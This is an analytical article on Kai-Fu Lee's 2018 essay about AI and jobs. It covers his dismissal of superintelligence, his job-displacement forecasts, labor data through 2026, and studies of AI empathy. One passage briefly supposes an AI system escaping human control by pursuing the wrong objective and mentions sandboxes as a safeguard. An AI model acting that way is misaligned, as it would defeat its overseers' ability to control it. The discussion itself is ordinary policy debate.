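# Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 essay "The Human Promise of the AI Revolution"

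## The essay, its readers and its dismissal of superintelligence

*The Human Promise of the AI Revolution* is an essay by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee, which The Wall Street Journal published on 14 September 2018. Lee argues that existing artificial intelligence (AI) will take over a huge share of human work in the coming decades and that machines cannot supply empathy or love. He wants governments to use the wealth AI creates to pay people for care work, community service and education. He adapted the essay from his book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, which came out eleven days later.

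### The author and his investments

Lee made his name in speech recognition. For his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, completed in 1988, he built a system that could transcribe continuous speech with a large vocabulary, whoever was speaking. He then worked at Apple, Silicon Graphics and Microsoft, where he set up a research laboratory in Beijing. He was president of Google China from 2005 to 2009, then founded the venture capital firm now called Sinovation Ventures, which he still headed when the essay appeared.

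Sinovation had invested in the kind of technology the essay warns about. *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, a related piece by Lee on the firm's website, describes its stake in Smart Finance, a company whose app does the work of a loan officer. The app lost money on bad loans at first, improved as it gathered more data, and was on course to make about 30 million loans that year. Lee's Journal essay uses almost the same job to show what AI can do. A human mortgage officer looks at a credit score, an income and an age, he writes, while an algorithm also weighs thousands of faint signals, such as the applicant's web browser. The essay does not mention Smart Finance, though the author's note gives Lee's position at Sinovation.

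It is hard to say in which direction this interest would bias Lee. An investor in automation would normally gain by playing down job losses, but Lee stresses them. (By about 2020 he was saying that only a few of Sinovation's roughly 40 AI investments would threaten jobs, according to the interviewer in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*.) But it also suits an investor to present AI as powerful enough to remake the economy and to dismiss fears of runaway machines as fantasy, though that dismissal has held up less well than the economic claim.

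### Readers and versions

The essay ran in the Journal's Review section, whose readers include many people who run companies or invest in them. Lee has good news for them. He puts chief executives among the safe professions and cites an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world's wealth by 2030, which he calls great news for people with capital and data. He asks businesses to create jobs that combine AI with "the human touch" instead of treating it merely as a way to cut costs. He never uses the word "tax", although his whole proposal rests on public spending.

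Lee is much harder on Silicon Valley. He thinks its leaders feel some real responsibility for what is coming, mixed with "fear of being targeted when the pitchforks come out". He says this is why they like the idea of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. Lee calls it a "magic wand" that would let them wish away the human mess and return to building products that make them rich. He refers to these leaders as "they" throughout, although he is a former Google executive.

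Lee's Chinese version of *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, on Sinovation's website, is longer and in places blunter. It says that technology companies are leading the AI revolution and so should also lead in creating more humane jobs, some of which will take deliberate effort to create. The Journal version makes only a general appeal to business. In the Chinese version, Lee accuses the Silicon Valley elite of seeing "users" where there are citizens, and "customers" where there are individuals. In the Journal, the elite sees "users" instead of "citizens, customers and human beings", so "customers" is now a term Lee favors rather than one he criticizes. Either Lee or an editor may have made this change, which suits a business newspaper.

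Lee had already put the central idea to a wider public that year in a TED talk, *How AI can save our humanity* (2018).

The essay leaves out some of what is in Lee's book. According to a review by AI and Faith, Lee estimates in the book that AI will be capable of automating close to half of all US jobs within ten to twenty years, though he expects actual losses to be lower. In the Journal essay, he writes only of "a huge portion of work". He also omits the contest between the United States and China, which fills the first half of the book. The interviewer in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* called the book "something of a bait and switch" because it starts with that contest and ends with jobs and the human heart.

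The third omission is Lee's illness. In September 2013 doctors diagnosed him with fourth-stage lymphoma. He had been getting up twice a night to answer email, and he now regretted the time he had not given to people he loved. "I realized my priorities were upside down," he told an audience during the book's launch, according to Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*. Without that story, the Journal essay presents love as what remains after subtracting the abilities of machines. This makes the argument simpler, but it also makes the value of love depend on a technical forecast. Most published replies address the book, so critics may be responding to material that readers of the Journal never saw.

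### The argument in five steps

1. AI that matches the whole range of human thought is very far off, so neither paradise nor catastrophe by superintelligence deserves much attention now.
2. Existing AI is enough to take over routine work, in offices as well as factories.
3. The gains will go to a few companies and people, while many others lose income and, with it, the sense that their lives have a purpose.
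4. Machines lack empathy, creativity and fine dexterity, which leaves people the work of caring for one another.
5. Governments should therefore pay a "Social Investment Stipend", a salary for care work, community service and education.

The technology behind the second step is deep learning, which Lee names in the Chinese version but not in the Journal. In deep learning, a layered network of simple computing units adjusts itself to large amounts of data until it does well on a measurable objective. Lee's examples of objectives are winning at Go and minimizing the default rate on loans. He calls such systems "narrow" because each masters a single domain.

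### The case against superintelligence

Lee begins by describing two camps. Utopians expect machines far cleverer than people to cure disease and solve climate change. Dystopians, among whom he names the entrepreneur Elon Musk, fear that people will lose the ability to understand or control such machines. Lee sides with neither. Both futures require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle "the incredible diversity of tasks done by the human brain". AGI would take several fundamental breakthroughs, each perhaps "many decades, if not centuries" away. Read literally, this estimate would put AGI in the late 2130s even if it took only three breakthroughs, made one after another at forty years each.

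Lee doesn't explain those durations in the essay, but he gives part of an explanation elsewhere. In the *Blueprint* piece, he complains that believers in a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence rapidly outgrows ours, extend the recent boom into the future. He thought the discoveries needed to sustain such growth were unlikely "for a hundred years, if ever". In the Project Syndicate interview, he said AI still lacked learning across several domains, learning independent of any domain, natural language understanding, common sense, planning, and learning from a small number of examples. He described the path to AGI as a series of advances, each at least as big as deep learning. If each of these abilities needs its own discovery, and discoveries of that size come once in a generation, the wait would be long.

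Instead, a single training method, applied on a vast scale, brought large advances together in several of the six abilities on Lee's earlier list. Speaking at The Economic Club of New York (2024), Lee explained that older AI had to be retrained for every domain, whereas the new language models learned from an enormous body of text by predicting the next word. He had found it "inconceivable" that this could lead to AGI. "I thought five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed," he said, and he conceded that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, "was proven right".

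Lee defended himself by saying that the result had surprised 99 percent of the AI community. That figure is his guess, though the surprise was certainly widespread. It is a better excuse for his forecast than for his tone, since in 2018 he had written that the scenarios "simply aren't possible" with current technology or any imminent breakthrough, and had told the Journal's readers to turn to other problems.

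Lee has also overestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*, Goldfisher reports that the journalist Steven Levy teased Lee about an old prediction that computers would transcribe speech as well as people within five years. Five years after making the prediction, Lee told Levy it would take another five.

### The premise in 2026

By September 2026 some prominent people in the AI industry thought AGI was already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed. One of these, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent in an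 unfamiliar environment without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves, and plan. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

This is directly relevant to Lee's list, because such a test requires planning and learning from little experience. It does not establish whether Astra can do everything a human brain does. The gap between the two scores also shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

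Forecasts have moved just as far. Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a definition close to Lee's, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that he expected one within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65, according to Digg's November 2026 report *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both men have spent their careers trying to build such a system, so their forecasts call for some caution. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known skeptic, attacked "overblown expectations" at a summit in New Delhi, but he too describes the wait in years, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away*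 (2026). Because the dispute is now about years, Lee's timescale of many decades or centuries for each breakthrough is no longer a reasonable basis for setting the subject aside.

Lee himself has since abandoned that position. At the 2025 conference that Goldfisher covered, he defined AGI as AI that does 90 percent of tasks better than 90 percent of humans. In February 2026 he held a public dialogue with the scholar Jiang Changjian. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE*, a summary by Li (2026), includes the forecast that AI able to complete 90 percent of human tasks will emerge within two to three years. This bar is slightly lower because it doesn't specify how well the AI must do the tasks, but the forecast is still far earlier than the 2130s. Lee now also runs 01.AI, a company that sells AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to businesses, so he again has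 a commercial reason to hold his view.

Some of Lee's old skepticism remains in a new form. In August 2026 he said that AI is ahead in "left brain" work but has no "right brain", and that AI models could never have come up with the iPhone or ChatGPT on their own (Beijing Daily, *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?*, 2026). He also doubts that AGI will come as a sudden leap that lets one company crush the rest, an idea he presents as American in his Financial Times interview with Olcott, *金融时报对话李开复* ("The Financial Times talks with Kai-Fu Lee"). In an interview with the business show Fortune Daily, he said that Chinese companies exist for profit and care less about winning a race to AGI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Chinese companies are born to make money*, 2026).

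Lee's views have shifted less on losing control of AI, which is what the dystopian camp actually worries about. At the Economic Club he called existential threats "legitimate problems" before moving on to business, and said he would favor a pause in AI development if anyone could enforce it, which he thought impossible. In 2025 he was still more worried about people misusing AGI than about machines becoming self-aware. But a system can escape control without being self-aware, by competently pursuing the wrong objective. He came closer to this concern when he told Olcott that a bad outcome from AI would almost certainly come from an American company, through abuse or through an error that left a door open.

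Lee gives his fullest reply in *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (Lee, 2026). He addresses the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and recommends "a safety engineering mindset": independent safety mechanisms, AI whose workings people can explain, and sandboxes (sealed environments for running a system safely). These aims are sensible, but they are still a research program, and nobody can yet promise that it will succeed with systems more capable than their makers. Lee now has to argue that engineers can contain the danger, which is much harder than dismissing it as remote, as he could in 2018.

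### What survives without the premise

Lee's forecast about routine work does not depend on AGI being distant. He based it on technology that already existed, and faster progress only strengthens it. But faster progress undermines his reassurance that non-routine work is safe. In 2018 he listed strategy among the abilities beyond AI's reach. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* that in December 2026 he put analytical work, brainstorming and strategy among the things most at risk. His worries about inequality and lost purpose do not depend on AGI being distant either, and they apply to more people if non-routine work is also at risk.

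Lee's claim about empathy is the easiest to challenge. He bases it on "the abilities of today's AI" and says the safe jobs are safe "at least for now", but an AI that could do everything a brain does could, by definition, also do a counselor's tasks. To keep his conclusion, he needs to argue instead that people will want care from other people however capable machines become. He made that argument in August 2026, when he said that people will only ever entrust their children or their safety to a person.

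The stipend could survive as a way of sharing wealth, and more capable AI might make it easier to afford. The case for using it to pay for professional training looks weaker if machines can soon do the new jobs too. The stipend also depends on a government that can still collect the proceeds of AI and decide how to spend them, and Musk's camp worried that this might not hold.

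## Why Lee expected AI to take over routine work

Lee bases his forecast about jobs on the kind of learning he describes in his mortgage example. Each faint signal about an applicant is almost worthless alone, but Lee writes that thousands of them together allow better predictions than the most discerning person could make.

Suppose one detail about a borrower raises the odds of default by 2 percent, too little for any lender to refuse a loan. A hundred independent details that each raised the odds that much would together multiply them by 1.02 to the power of 100, or about seven. Real details overlap, so their combined effect is smaller, but no loan officer could learn so many small effects from experience.

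In a 2018 interview about the book, on *Episode 74* of Voices in AI, Lee said this kind of learning needs a single domain, plenty of data, past cases that someone has labeled with the right decision or outcome, and new cases that resemble them. He thought that probably more than half of the tasks people do were routine enough to meet these conditions.

### From tasks to jobs

A job usually consists of many tasks, and it can survive the loss of some of them. Lee's interviewer, Byron Reese, said that his father sold insurance for 30 years while machines took over well over half of his work, and still had a job at the end. Lee replied that AI could perhaps do 10 percent of paralegals' work then, 50 percent in ten years and 80 percent in fifty, and that the number of paralegals would shrink as that share grew.

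Suppose there are 100 paralegals and AI takes over half their work. If demand for their work stays the same, only 50 are needed. But a cheaper service may attract clients who used to go without, and if demand doubles, all 100 keep their jobs. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work, demand must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) to save every job. That means an 11 percent rise if AI does 10 percent of the work, and fivefold growth if it does 80 percent.

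Whether demand grows enough to preserve jobs depends on how clients respond to lower prices. If wages are the only cost and firms pass on all their savings, automating half the work halves the price. Employment then falls unless demand at least doubles. Lee gave no reason to expect demand to grow less than this. Reese expected strong growth, citing cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and needed more tellers. Lee bet that tellers would be "largely gone in ten years", or by 2028.

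His better argument was that a new company can replace a whole way of doing business. The loan app his firm had backed lent money without loan officers, rather than taking over some of their tasks at a bank. He was also investing in automated restaurants, which he expected to sell food at a third to a half of the usual price. McDonald's could then lose customers, and its cashiers could lose their jobs, even if McDonald's itself never bought a robot. Any extra demand from the low prices would go to the automated restaurants, which would have few workers.

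In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee thought the debate about whether AI would replace workers missed the point, because there is no limit to what people would like done. He asked instead how much skill a technology requires of the workers who use it. A bulldozer does the work of hundreds of people with shovels but needs a skilled driver, so it raises the reward for skill. A cotton gin needs a less skilled worker than those it replaced. McAfee expected AI to resemble the bulldozer, partly because Lee described it as narrow, which made it sound like a tool for experts. That reason has weakened now that one model can work across many domains.

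### Three classes of job and a missing fourth

Lee sorts jobs by whether they are repetitive and whether they are social. Fast-food preparers and insurance adjusters do repetitive, asocial work, and he expects AI to take over their jobs entirely. Bartenders and doctors do repetitive but social work, and he expects AI to do many of their core tasks while people still deal with the customer or patient. He considers a third group, "from social workers to CEOs", safe for now because their work demands creativity, strategy and sociability.

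The essay's classes leave out work that is neither repetitive nor social. The book includes it in a chart with four zones: the Danger Zone, the Human Veneer, the Slow Creep and the Safe Zone. All but the Slow Creep roughly match the essay's classes. The Slow Creep covers jobs such as plumbing, which requires few social skills but presents a different problem in every house. Lee expects machines to take on this work gradually.

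Lee was still using plumbers as an example in August 2026, though by then he classified jobs differently. According to Beijing Daily, he advised people to move from data-rich fields and "closed" ones, such as the assembly line, to open-ended work, such as repairing air conditioners. He also said manual work still offers plenty of openings because robots lag behind AI models. In the essay, he had expected AI to hit white-collar professionals "just as hard" as factory workers. The book was closer to his present view, since by McAfee's account it predicted that AI would affect office work more because robots are difficult and expensive.

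### The argument from history

Lee disputes the optimists' argument that new technology has nearly always created more jobs than it destroyed. He bases his comparison on the few inventions that changed hundreds of industries, since most change only one industry or one kind of labor. He counts three in the past three centuries: steam, electricity and information technology. Steam and electricity created more jobs than they destroyed, partly by splitting a craftsman's work into simple tasks for dozens of factory workers. Information technology is a doubtful case, since economists often blame it for the loss of US factory jobs and for widening income gaps. Three cases with mixed results are too few to support either the optimists' forecast or Lee's.

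Lee argues that AI differs from earlier technological revolutions in scope and speed. The steam engine took over only physical labor, but AI can also do mental work. The Industrial Revolution took centuries to spread beyond Europe and the United States, while companies all over the world are adopting AI at the same time. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that earlier revolutions took a century or longer, which gave people time to invent new jobs, but that AI gives them about one generation.

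Reese disputed this history. He said the United States went from getting 5 percent of its power from steam to 95 percent in 22 years, and nobody could find the change in the unemployment figures. Lee then changed his argument. His firm was backing companies that aimed to replace workers in seven categories, including cashiers, fruit pickers and customer service staff. He estimated that the seven categories covered about 150 million jobs worldwide and said he couldn't name the jobs that would replace them. That he couldn't name them is weak evidence that they won't appear, because, as Reese pointed out, nobody in 1993 could have named the jobs the internet would create.

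In a 2018 review of *AI Superpowers* for the New York Journal of Books, Robert D. Atkinson, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, accused Lee of the "lump of labor fallacy", the belief that a job lost to automation is gone for good. Atkinson argued that companies automate to save money, and the savings go into lower prices or higher wages. People spend that money, and companies have to hire workers to meet the new demand. In the paralegal example, clients who pay less for legal work would spend the difference on something else.

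But Lee told Reese that, given enough time, AI would probably create at least as many jobs as it destroyed, and that 15 years was too short. Atkinson's mechanism sets no deadline for the new jobs to appear, and it doesn't ensure that the people who lost the old ones will get them.

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey debated Atkinson in The Wall Street Journal's *Will AI Destroy More Jobs Than It Creates Over the Next Decade?* (2019), though neither mentioned Lee. Frey points out that average real wages in England stagnated from 1770 to 1840, while output per head grew by 46 percent. So the average worker went seventy years without a raise in the age of steam, which Lee counts as a success. Frey also cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each industrial robot replaced about 3.3 US jobs between 1990 and 2007. Atkinson replies that productivity and hours of work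 rose together in 15 European countries from 1997 to 2015. Both could be right, because an economy can add jobs overall while the workers who compete with robots lose theirs.

Frey's history supports Lee on timing, but Frey calls concerns about widespread technological unemployment "surely exaggerated". In 2013, he and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs could be automated. In his *Blueprint* piece, Lee cited their study for the much stronger claim that AI "will replace half of human jobs".

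### Monopolies and incomes

Lee calls AI "inherently monopolistic" because a company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. One company ends up with massive profits while its rivals languish.

He expects a similar split among workers. The safe professions include chief executives and attorneys, but also home care nurses and hairstylists. Some of these people will have to compete with "a vast pool of desperate fellow workers", so a nurse could keep her job but lose income. According to AI and Faith, Lee's book cites a study in which the consulting firm Bain calculated that displacement and wage suppression together would affect 80 percent of workers.

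Atkinson asks why, if owners keep the gains from technology, the rate of business profit has barely changed in half a century while productivity has more than doubled. His answer is competition. McAfee makes a similar point about the seven companies that Lee says dominate AI. Many reasonably competitive industries have only four or five, so businesses that need AI should be able to shop around. (McAfee has worked for two of the seven, Google and Microsoft, and advises an institute created by a third, Alibaba.)

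McAfee also notes that data loses its value at different speeds. A labeled photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge stays useful for decades, while data about the news is outdated within a day. Lee's cycle should therefore be stronger in web search, where the company with the most queries learns first what people want, than in photograph recognition. This is a good reason to drop the word "inherently", but it does less to answer Lee's worry about wages, which could fall in a crowded profession no matter how fiercely AI companies compete.

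### How many jobs, and by when

The essay gives no percentage, but Lee has given several elsewhere. Sinovation Ventures' *A global AI expert identifies the skills you need to thrive* includes the book's figure. Lee made a bolder forecast in an undated article, *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*. ITPro's *AI expert claims 40% of jobs could be automated within 15 years* reports another figure, which he gave on the television program 60 Minutes.

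| Where | Lee's forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The essay, 2018 | AI wipes out "a huge portion of work" | "the coming decades" |
| The book, 2018 | AI is technically able to replace 40 to 50% of US jobs | 15 years |
| Voices in AI, 2018 | AI displaces perhaps 20 to 45% of jobs | 15 years |
| Article on UBI, undated | Roughly half of all jobs disappear | 10 years |
| 60 Minutes | AI could automate 40% of jobs | 15 years |
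| Fortune conference, December 2026 | AI displaces more than 40% of jobs | No new date |

These forecasts measure different things. A job is technically replaceable if AI could do its tasks, even if no employer ever uses AI for them. Lee told Reese that loyalty, pensions, unions and regulation are all obstacles to replacing workers, and that he was not predicting 50 percent unemployment. In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, McGregor guessed that reviewers would seize on the number and urged readers to notice the words "technical ability". Atkinson's review omitted those words and said Lee assumes that AI "will replace" 40 to 50 percent of jobs and that unemployment will reach 20 to 25 percent. In response, Atkinson cited other studies that put the share of jobs replaced at 10 to 25 percent.

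Lee invited the misreading by saying in the UBI article, without that qualifier, that half of all jobs "will disappear" in a decade. Fortune (2024) revisited a version of this forecast with a deadline of 2027. At other times he has been much vaguer, telling IEEE Spectrum that it was debatable whether the jobs would go in 15, 20 or 30 years. McAfee found it "a delicious irony" that Lee, who puts such weight on data, made forecasts without data to support them.

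Lee's earlier forecast, which Ganglani dates to 2019, was that AI could displace about 40 percent of jobs worldwide within 15 years. Ganglani reports that in December 2026 Lee called 40 percent "a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents had advanced faster than he predicted. This latest revision has the same gap, because faster progress is a good reason to raise an estimate of what AI can do, but Lee would also have to show that employers are replacing people sooner than he expected before raising his estimate of displacement.

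### Driving, diagnosis and customer support

The essay names driving a car, diagnosing a disease and providing customer support as tasks that AI would take over. Driving is the clearest test of this prediction so far, because there are figures for both self-driving vehicles and professional drivers.

McAfee criticized Lee for discussing Uber without drivers "in a couple of years", and thought autonomous driving was getting further away. Lee was too early, but driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in parts of the United States. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of each paid trip. The service had reached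 14 cities by that month, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

Some drivers may already be feeling the effect. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data firm Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing fits Lee's argument but doesn't prove that Waymo is the cause. A count of jobs could miss the drivers' loss, since it shows up first as fewer hours and less pay.

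Lee told Reese that machines would one day outdo radiologists at diagnosis. He said many people in medicine had disagreed with him two years earlier, but in 2018 a radiology conference had discussed when radiologists' jobs would be gone. In his debate with Frey, Atkinson expected AI to help clinicians improve their diagnoses without putting primary-care doctors out of work. Lee made a similar forecast, telling IEEE Spectrum that once AI made the diagnosis, doctors could spend longer with each patient, so more doctors would be needed, though perhaps with less training.

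AI should displace customer support workers early, because mistakes there do little harm. McAfee predicted that AI would spread slowly wherever failure does serious harm, and he named customer service chat as one of its early successes. In 2018 Lee said of customer service jobs displaced by AI that "they're just gone". But McAfee noted that the chat software passes a customer to a human when it can't help. As long as it does, a company still needs some staff, though fewer for the same number of inquiries.

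### Employment in 2026

Studies of the wider labor market find that any damage from AI falls mostly on the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean AI has destroyed 19 percent of those jobs. Some young people may have found work in other occupations.

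The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Employers who need fewer people often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so this could be the start of what Lee predicted. It could also be a temporary slump in hiring that happens to hit these occupations harder.

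Canadian evidence supports taking the second possibility seriously. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline in youth hiring.

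These studies cannot refute the book's forecast, which concerns what AI will be able to do by 2033, but they are evidence against the claim that half of all jobs would disappear within a decade. That decade ends in 2027, and researchers still disagree about whether AI has reduced hiring at all. About seven years remain for Lee's estimate of 20 to 45 percent displacement to come true, which would require displacement to accelerate sharply. The recent pace of AI progress makes that possible, but employment data up to 2026 cannot show whether it will happen.

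In a September 2026 report that Ganglani summarizes, the McKinsey Global Institute projects that the US economy will lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. About 160 million Americans work, so the losses would equal a little over a fifth of jobs, near the bottom of Lee's range. The projected net gain supports Atkinson, though it depends on McKinsey's assumptions about jobs that don't exist yet. McKinsey also expects that about 11 million workers will have to change occupation and that only about one in seven displaced workers will have a smooth path to a new job. Reese had told Lee that everyone would simply move up to a slightly harder job, which Lee called "a utopian escalation". McKinsey's projection supports Lee on this point.

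## The claim that machines cannot care for people

Lee bases the hopeful half of the essay on three limits he sees in AI. He says that AI cannot choose its own goals or think creatively, and that it lacks empathy, which he defines as "the ability to make another person feel understood and cared for". He also says that robots lack the "delicate dexterity" to look after an infant or an old person.

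Nearly everything Lee recommends depends on machines being unable to care for people. He wants businesses to create jobs in health care and education in which AI supplies the insight and people deliver it, because he thinks only people can do so with compassion. His proposed stipend is meant to "double down on what separates us from machines". If machines could provide both emotional and physical care, care would no longer separate people from machines, and Lee would need another reason to build an economy around it.

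### Creativity and goals

Lee's claim that machines cannot think creatively has held up worst. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Inventing one seems to count as creative thinking in mathematics under any reasonable definition.

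His remark about goals holds up better. The mathematician Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and people had long since decided it was worth proving. Lee similarly argued that AI models could never have come up with the iPhone because no data could have shown them it was worth trying, according to Eastmoney's *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑”* (2026) ("Kai-Fu Lee: In the age of AI, the human advantage is the 'right brain'"). Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, while nobody could be sure the iPhone would succeed until people bought it.

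### Three meanings of "cannot care"

Someone who says that a machine cannot care may mean that it feels nothing, that it cannot make people feel understood, or that people will not accept it in place of a human being. Whether a machine feels anything is a philosophical question. Even if it feels nothing, that alone would not protect anyone's job, because a company can sell a machine's comfort as long as customers find it comforting. The other two claims are relevant to jobs, and researchers can test both.

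Lee defines empathy only by its effect on the other person. By that standard, a machine with no inner life would have empathy if it made people feel understood and cared for.

### Feeling understood

In short written exchanges, AI already meets Lee's standard, at least as onlookers judge it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read brief first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. Each account came with one reply by a person and one by ChatGPT, and participants rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale.

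The third experiment had 247 participants and used human replies from trained crisis line workers in Toronto. ChatGPT's replies scored 4.08 on average and the crisis workers' replies scored 3.47. ChatGPT led by 0.38 points among the participants who knew which reply was which, about half of the total, and by 0.83 points among those who didn't know.

The experts in this comparison were five volunteers trained to help people by telephone, but here they wrote to imaginary people. The raters were not in distress. Training may also make little difference in this kind of writing. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 participants judged replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment. For seeing the other person's perspective, they rated the AI replies 4.95, those by human experts 4.23 and those by untrained people 4.11. The difference between the two human groups was not significant.

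Similar evidence casts doubt on Lee's division of labor in medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, covers eight studies that measured empathy, in which AI's replies generally did as well as physicians' or better. In one, 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing who had written them, and gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 2.70. The length of the answers may explain part of the gap. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that in an earlier study of this kind ChatGPT wrote much longer answers than the doctors, who may have been short of time.

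A machine can express empathy without feeling it because it has learned from people who did. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the process to averaging many people's guesses, which cancels out their individual errors, and calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy".

The comfort AI offers is also formulaic. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,265 replies by six AI models with 1,290 by people. A single template, built from moves such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing what the person said, fits 83 to 90 percent of the AI replies, though only 60 to 83 percent in a second sample. People's replies varied more. This kind of comfort therefore comes close to what Lee calls repetitive work, which may be why machines learned it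 so well. Someone who receives replies with the same structure every night may tire of them, and a single rating would not show that.

### Accepting comfort from a machine

People value the same words less when they believe a machine wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described emotional situations of their own and received replies. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive. In one of the studies the difference came to about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect, according to a student project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*

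The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that labeling a reply as human or AI hardly mattered when the reply showed only that the writer understood, but did matter when it expressed shared feeling or concern. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get one from AI at once. Some even waited just to have a person read what they had written, with no reply at all. So whether machines feel anything does affect jobs indirectly, because some people want the feeling to be real.

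One of these results complicates Lee's plan to combine AI with the human touch. Participants found a reply less empathic when they suspected that the person who sent it had used AI to help write it. A nurse or teacher who relies on AI for the right words may therefore seem less caring.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labeled. In four studies of 148 to 196 participants each, people chose the human reply 57 to 62 percent of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard. This was true even in the last study, in which participants described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

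That is a weak preference for humans, but participants saw only the AI replies they had asked for, which could have inflated the ratings. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, addressed this by asking people what they wanted and then assigning them a partner at random. In two experiments, 944 participants had a five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience with either an AI model or a human stranger. Those who wanted AI and got it rated the conversation much higher than those who talked to a person did. Those who wanted a person but got AI rated it about the same as a human conversation, except that they were somewhat more satisfied.

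Another AI model rated the AI as equally empathic toward both groups. The difference came from what people wanted. This gives Lee some support, since even skillful AI had little advantage with people who preferred to talk to a human. But 70 percent of participants in one experiment and 63 percent in the other initially asked for AI, mostly because they expected it to be less judgmental.

Preferences also changed quickly. After the conversation, 70 percent of those who had talked to AI wanted AI the next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily, and the preferences of those whose conversations turned personal shifted from humans toward AI. In the short experiments, Shi and colleagues offered only a stranger as the human alternative. At the start of the longer study, where "human" could also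 mean a friend or a therapist, more people preferred a human.

Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited by the Association for Psychological Science. Many people therefore accept at least some of this support from a machine, though they may still want it from people too.

### Effects over several weeks

Feeling understood for five minutes may not help a person much. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a longer test of a chatbot called Therabot. The trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers prompted 106 of them to use Therabot daily for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more among the users. Their depression symptoms fell by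 an average of 51 percent and their anxiety symptoms by 31 percent, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Users also rated their bond with the bot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

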